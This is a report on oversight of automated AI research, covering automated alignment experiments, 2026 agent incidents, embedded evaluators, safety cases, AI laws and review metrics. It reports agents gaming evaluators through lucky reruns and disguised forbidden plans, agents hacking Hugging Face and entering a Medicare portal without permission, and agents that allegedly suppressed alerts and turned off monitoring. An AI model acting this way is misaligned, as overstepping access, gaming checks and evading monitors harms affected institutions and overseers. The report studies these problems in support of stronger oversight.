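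The risk of collapse also depends heavily on whether the text is filtered. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 74% of the agents' training methods used text written by the model being trained, often selected or labelled by fixed rules. The best methods improved the models. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely at companies that keep their old data and filter the new, but a plausible mistake that passes the filter is harder to prevent.

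### A wrong safety finding

An error can last for years without doing serious damage. Large-scale harm needs several other conditions, and the chain breaks if any one of them fails. In research on AI safety, it would go like this:

1. A research system wrongly concludes that a model, or a way of training it, is safe.
2. Tests and reviewers miss the error.
3. A company relies on the conclusion to train or release a successor.
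4. The successor behaves dangerously in a situation the tests did not cover, with enough access to cause great harm.
5. People cannot contain the harm in time.

Companies have already started to automate this kind of work. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built agents that do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever a user believes. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score. Each team of agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until it stopped improving.

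The score on each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half its gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps scores 40% overall, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall.

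The researchers took precautions against agents gaming the evaluator. Before each run, one copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. The description was then frozen so that the agent could not change it after seeing the result. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to a further benchmark that they were not told about. The researchers also tested the chosen methods on larger models and with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

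For all ten faults, models trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models did better than the untrained model on almost every Petri test. This is good evidence that the agents changed the models' behaviour and did not just learn the tests. The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults where people had proposed any. That comparison is weaker, as the paper acknowledges, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any scores.

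A later check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan, and some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the monitors were Claude models too, and they worked partly by reading the agents' reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that they caught most of the cheating, and warns that this might not be true of future models.

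The most relevant test for the chain above used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released version, closed 72%.

This result is less secure than that of the main experiment, where Petri was an independent test because nobody had used it to choose the methods. In this case, Sonnet 5 was optimising its Petri score directly, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 such scores. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or become more aware of being tested, but they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

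Shorter accounts leave out some of these caveats. Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities," while the paper says they *largely* preserved capabilities, and it measured only three kinds. A method failed that check only if its whole 95% confidence interval fell below the original model's score, so a method that caused a small loss could pass. The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a stronger title than the paper, which limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. A manager who read only the summary might be more confident than the experiment justifies.

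#### Whether to rely on automated alignment research

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is optimistic about this approach in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people only need to build a system that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could still read and understand that system's work, because it would be in their own field. If its judgement were poor, it could compensate by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting results several times.

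Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up capabilities work while safety work is still limited by how fast people can work. He sees many ways that automating alignment research could fail, but thinks people should be "trying extremely hard" to make it work. Refusing to automate safety research is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

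Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about behaviour in the real world. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

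Another such task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. Ten studies each test the model. Each is certain to give a reassuring result if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of giving one if it is dangerous. All ten results are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would give reassuring results even if the model were dangerous. The chance of danger is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher. More studies with the same assumption would barely lower it.

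This is a strong objection to Leike's suggestion of repeating results, since repetition by similar models removes chance errors but not mistakes the models share. A reader replying to his essay makes the same point and adds that judgement calls occur throughout a research project, so people cannot check them separately. But Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often such mistakes would occur, and they accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch.

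Chen and colleagues respond that their agents worked on problems where fixed benchmarks rather than human judgement determine whether a method works. This is a fair response for the ten faults they studied, but it does not address faults that nobody has thought to measure, which they list as a limitation. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far a good score supports releasing a model. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also rejects the view that current models are aligned well enough to take over the research, partly because dishonesty and gaming of evaluators remain unsolved.

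A sensible policy on this evidence is to let agents look for fixes to faults that people can measure, but to require different evidence before treating a model as safe overall. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the reviewers by having one team hide errors in a body of research and another try to find them. A company that ran this test would at least know how often its reviewers miss the kinds of errors it planted.

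Later failures may not correct an accepted error safely. In most fields, a wrong result leads to a failed experiment, but here the failed experiment could be the release of a dangerous model. This is less of a problem if companies release models gradually and can withdraw them, because an early failure might then be small. It is a much greater problem if the model behaves well until it has more access.

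### A common flaw in critical software

A fault in widely used software could also cause great harm without any AI system behaving dangerously. The conditions are:

1. Agents put the same flaw into a shared component, or into many separate programs.
2. Tests and reviewers miss it.
3. Hospitals, banks, power companies or other essential services install the software.
4. Something triggers the flaw in many places at about the same time.
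5. Backup systems have the same flaw, or repairs take too long.

A human error has already come close to this. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. People noticed the error almost at once and the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand.

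AI could make this more likely if it leads different suppliers to make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital's main system and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If the failures have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for two reviewers in the previous section gives about 0.11%, or about eleven times as many days. Buying software from two companies gives less protection if the same language model wrote both products.

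An operator can limit the damage by installing an update on 1% of its machines first. This works well for a flaw that causes failures immediately, as CrowdStrike's did. It helps little if the flaw has no effect until a particular date or until an attacker finds it. The Bun port shows that AI-written code can reach millions of machines within weeks with some faults undiscovered, but those faults were minor and its developers fixed them. None of the AI-written code discussed here has caused a failure like CrowdStrike's.

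### An agent with a false belief about its task

An agent can do harm directly if it acts on real systems. The chain is shorter in this case:

1. The agent has a false belief about what its task requires or permits.
2. It has access to real systems, or finds a way to get it.
3. It acts before anyone who could stop it understands what is happening.
4. The action is severe, and people cannot reverse it.

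Several incidents in 2026 help measure the delay in the third condition. The table combines dates from OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with allegations from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November.

| Incident | When the agents acted | When people knew or responded |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
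| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | OpenAI allegedly detected it within minutes, but people stepped in two hours later |

Hugging Face knew about the intrusion within three days of its end, but OpenAI took seven days to connect it with its own agents. The agents had already finished when people were piecing together what had happened. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 3,500 a day.

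For part of the 84 days in the Medicare case, OpenAI knew something it had not yet told the government. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the company apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have shared its first findings sooner. The list of affected Australian institutions grew from four to five on 4 October, more than three months after the June training run. People may therefore learn the full extent of an incident well after they learn that it happened.

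The September run suggests that faster detection is not enough. According to the lawsuit, the system did not stop automatically when OpenAI detected the behaviour. No court has tested this allegation, but if it is right, an automatic stop would have done more good than faster detection. At July's average rate, two hours is enough time for nearly 300 actions.

It is less clear that the agents held false beliefs. The model in the Medicare case had the ordinary task of finding out how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figures, it gained access it was not supposed to have. It may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or simply pursued the answer. In the Hugging Face case, investigators believe the agent was looking for solutions to its test, which sounds more like gaming the evaluator than an honest misunderstanding.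 The delay matters whether or not the agents' beliefs were false, because nobody can correct a belief or behaviour they don't know about.

Neither incident was a catastrophe. Hugging Face said that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, and OpenAI said that its model did not reach any Medicare patient records. This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that the risk is very low. California alleges more than 80 incidents at OpenAI, of which the company had made 27 public. If each incident had the same independent chance of becoming a catastrophe, 80 incidents without one would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to almost 4% per incident. Many of the 80 may have been trivial, which would make the record even less informative about serious incidents. More capable agents with wider access could also be more dangerous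 than the ones tested so far.

The record also includes only the incidents that someone found. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the lawsuit's claim that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

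Physical work usually gives people more time to notice a mistake. In the drug and protein projects that Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe, people carried out every physical experiment, so someone could have questioned the plan before an experiment began. That protection would weaken if robots took over the laboratory work, and it did not apply at Hugging Face, where every step took place on a computer.

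## Who is required to check, and what they can see

In most of the cases so far, the people who ran the system also decided whether anyone would check its work. Gusev and Bernal Neira chose to release output they had not fully reviewed, and OpenAI chose to publish manuscripts without formal proofs. Companies, governments and journals could each take that choice away by requiring someone independent to examine AI-written code or AI-made findings before anyone uses them. Outsiders would also need some way to tell whether the check had happened.

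### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies use new models in their own research before the public gets them. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Ordinary mistakes raise the same problem, because a bug that an agent writes into a model's training code has already shaped the model by the time an outsider tests it.

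On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed, as the first step of his plan, that evaluators work inside the companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same "employee-like access."

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six-person team has office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

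OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers four evaluators. The table draws on NDTV, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
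| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence to publish what staff say |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
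| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo won the right to explain publicly the limits of its assessment, so readers should at least learn what the team could not assess. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential.

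More importantly, thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An evaluator could find that a model behaves well without learning whether anyone reviewed the code that trained it.

Six people cannot read everything Anthropic's engineers merge, but they could check a random sample of merged changes to see whether someone else had reviewed them. Evaluators can report what they find, but the company decides whether to use a model or a piece of code. The companies also choose their evaluators, and NDTV reports that both companies initially sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

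### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Under this approach, the company has to justify going ahead, whereas usually it can go ahead until a reviewer finds a fault.

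OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star," because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

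Under the guidelines, developers should check training data with both agents and people, penalise models that exploit their tests, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. This pause would address the two-hour delay alleged in the September incident, if the monitor recognises the behaviour.

By 18 November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, and monitors all internal deployments that use tools. It describes review by OpenAI's own advisory group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board, but no outside approval. At least one outside group, Transluce, will see some of the safety-case documents and the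 reasoning in them.

A safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. If AI agents both run and review the studies it relies on, those studies may all share one false assumption. To check for this, an independent reader would need to see the experiments as well as the argument.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also ask for access to source code and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

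The EU's AI Act does not require the European Commission to inspect a model before anyone uses it. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company that markets the model must consider risks from its development, but most of the rules may not apply to a model that stays in-house. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to bring in independent evaluators, except in some cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

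American state laws address internal use more directly, but mostly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (quoted in Chan et al.). Developers also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to a state office, so the government may learn more than the public. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law, including on internal use, and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

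Neither law requires anyone independent to check a result before the company relies on it. Companies also have some discretion over what their procedures cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers models deployed externally but covers those used internally only "in some cases".

Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits, starting in 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its stated procedures, and expecting one may encourage the company to keep better records. But if a fault appears at a random time, the next annual audit would be six months away on average, while the Bun port took 11 days from start to merge. How much an audit reveals about internal research depends on whether the auditor can examine models and code that never leave the company.

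In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The pledge has already had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its November assessments to the accord. Those assessments cover training and internal use, but OpenAI negotiated their scope.

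Smaller organisations often fall outside these laws. According to Lawfare, provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They would not apply to a university group with a few commercial subscriptions, like the one at Purdue. Older laws still cover some uses. For example, a drug proposed by an AI system needs the same clinical trials as any other. But none of the four AI laws requires anyone to check an ordinary scientific finding before other researchers build on it.

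Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrays political institutions as very slow. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he calls for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, including automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, as aviation regulators can with aircraft. The proposal would require independent checks before release, but whether they also covered the months of internal use would depend on when the tests took place.

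### Checking in science

Journals and conferences have work reviewed before they accept it, but reviewers usually read only the paper, not the full record behind it. *Nature* does not allow language models as authors and asks researchers to document any use of them in the methods section. ICLR, a leading AI conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models for its 2026 meeting and held the authors responsible for the content. NeurIPS asks authors whether they have provided code and data, but generally accepts "no" as an answer. None of these rules stops authors from posting an unreviewed paper online first, as OpenAI did with its 722 manuscripts.

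*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that peer review depends on being able to question authors and hold them responsible. An agent has no career to lose, and its explanation of a decision may not reflect how it made it. The paper proposes three substitutes.

The first is *observable-by-default* work, in which research tools automatically record an agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, and link each conclusion to the experiments and data behind it. If someone later found an error in a dataset, the system could flag every result that used it. This would help limit the spread of errors as well as detect them. Luo and colleagues' test suggests that reviewers need such records, but Mo notes that no major journal requires researchers to submit them.

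Mo also wants checking done in tiers. Machines would check everything for consistency and basic statistical errors, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and high-stakes claims would get a full human review. Agents would also have to stop for review at certain points, such as when they moved from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or after using a set amount of computing power.

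In her example, a biology lab has 10,000 candidate compounds, and 1% of them look good only because of quirks in the data. If people properly examine a random 300, they will find three bad ones on average, and the chance that they find none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So they will probably learn that something is wrong, but about 97 bad compounds will remain among those they did not examine. They would then need to identify the quirks and have a machine check the remaining compounds for them.

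Finally, papers would state what the AI contributed, give the model version and settings, and name the person responsible for verifying each contribution. Naming someone makes it harder to assume that a colleague did the checking. But it doesn't give that person more time to check, so people could end up signing off on more work that nobody has read.

Mo estimates that the gap between output and checking could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. She extrapolates METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, and assumes that checking capacity stays constant. The estimate is much too confident. A longer task does not always take proportionally longer to check, as Lean proofs show, and the tools she recommends would increase checking capacity. Her proposals are useful even if the gap grows far more slowly. She also acknowledges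 their drawbacks, including storage demands, threats to privacy, and extra work that small research groups may struggle to manage.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes a different way to divide review between people and models. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix of any length. Human reviewers would read the brief and judge whether the question is worthwhile, the approach convincing, and the likely gain worth the effort. Models would rerun the code, recompute the statistics and query the data again, then give the reviewers a checklist. A paper would have to pass both the human review and the model checks.

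Kostakos is right that good prose is no longer evidence that a paper took much work, and that a reviewer can learn more from a rerun of the analysis than from skimming a methods section. But human reviewers would stop looking at the parts where automated research often goes wrong. An appealing brief could describe a method the program never used, and Shen and colleagues' audit showed that rerunning the code would not necessarily reveal this.

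Kostakos leaves open who would audit the models that do the checking. Mo argues that the chain of checks must end with human judgement, because a second AI system may need checking as much as the first. The two proposals would work better together. Models could examine the whole appendix, as Kostakos wants, while people used Mo's traces to examine a random sample of both the appendices and the checklists. A venue could publish how often the human and machine checks disagreed, so that outsiders could judge how much a passed checklist means.

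### Measuring whether review works

Rules about access do not show whether review is working. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, five of which directly concern whether people are keeping up. No AI company appears to publish any of the five in full, though some have released related information.

| Metric | What it would reveal | How it could mislead | Closest published information |
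|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run, and who oversees it | Staff may understate AI's role, and the survey does not measure whether decisions were good | Anthropic's estimate of the share of research work that Claude "led" |
| Researchers' time | How many hours go into reviewing AI output | Hours do not measure attention or quality | Anthropic's staff poll, which asked about productivity |
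| Retrospectives on missed errors | How often defects escape each level of review, and how long they last | Some defects stay hidden, and companies may define them differently | Anthropic's test of its code reviewer on bugs behind past incidents |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Better detection can look like worse behaviour | OpenAI's reports on some of its incidents |
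| Permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take without human approval | People may grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them | OpenAI's general rules for training and internal use |

Records of review time need to be compared with output. If engineers doubled their reviewing from five hours a week to ten while the amount of code grew eightfold, the company could truthfully report twice as much human review, but each line would get a quarter as much time.

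Counts of subversion incidents have a similar problem, because they depend on how many attempts the monitors catch. If AI systems make 100 attempts in a year and monitors catch 20%, the company records 20. If they make 60 the next year and better monitors catch half, it records 30. The published number rises by 50% although attempts fall by 40%. Chan and colleagues recommend recording how the company detected each incident and how severe it was, which would help readers interpret the change. Planting known attempts would help more, because it would show what share the monitors catch.

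Retrospectives are the most useful of the five because they measure the oversight gap directly, but they are also the easiest to misread. In the earlier example, 20% of sensitive changes and 1.25% of routine ones contain a defect. If people review only the sensitive changes and find 60% of the defects, 8% of the reviewed changes still contain one, compared with 1.25% of the unreviewed changes. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that review makes code worse. A company can avoid this mistake by randomly assigning some changes of each type to different levels of review, and comparing sensitive changes only with other sensitive changes.

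The metrics would be more informative together, because each one alone could look reassuring or have an innocent explanation. For example, a permission list might require human approval for every training run, but the survey might show that people almost always accept the AI's recommendation, and the time records might show that they spend two minutes on it.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with the decision survey, time records and permission lists; they consider retrospectives the hardest to set up. They suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially, including AI use in high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Their list for governments leaves out retrospectives. This is understandable given the work involved, but regulators could then learn how much work AI companies automate without learning how many errors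 get through. Companies would also produce most of the data, so someone outside would need to verify it.

### Whether to slow down

If review cannot keep up, developers could slow down until it does. About 1,300 employees of AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, signed a statement in support of having that option. *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reproduces in full in *Import AI 467*, warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and argues that society may need to "buy time" to strengthen oversight.

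The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the difficulty as a collective action problem, since any company or country that slows down alone may fall behind.

At OpenAI, Altman and president Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Each time a model was about to cross a set threshold, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards. People could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

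Some companies have already slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and says the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic should go further and hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a rival catches up.

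Mo argues that science needs better checking rather than slower adoption of AI, because slowing down would "sacrifice genuine benefits." Delaying a medical discovery harms the patients it would have helped, even though nobody can identify them. Chan and colleagues note that faster research could bring defences against misuse sooner, along with the dangers, so a slowdown might delay both.

Despite its proposal, OpenAI also defends competition between AI companies, arguing that it gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. It says common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without penalising the careful ones. Rules can also impose costs on smaller companies. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether the revenue thresholds in state laws spare them the burden of compliance.

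A pause helps with review only if people use it to improve review. The team in the earlier example, which received 50 changes a day and could review 40, could clear the backlog that built up over 20 days with a five-day pause. If it then returned to 50 a day, the same backlog would build up in another 20 days. Over each 25-day cycle, the team would handle an average of 40 changes a day, the same as if it had limited its intake from the start. If it used the pause to build tools that raised its capacity to 50, it would not need to keep pausing.

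The two sides disagree partly about how quickly checking can improve while development continues. Mo's position is strongest for work that people can check easily or correct later, such as a formal proof or an ordinary software update. The case for slowing down is strongest when checks are weak and a mistake could be irreversible, as when a company relies on automated research to decide whether a powerful model is safe. A company could slow down the second kind of work without delaying the first.

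Any shared limit would also need a measure that outsiders can verify. OpenAI proposes using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better), along with other tests. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' progress on this measure, but InfoCom reports that the values come from the company's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them.
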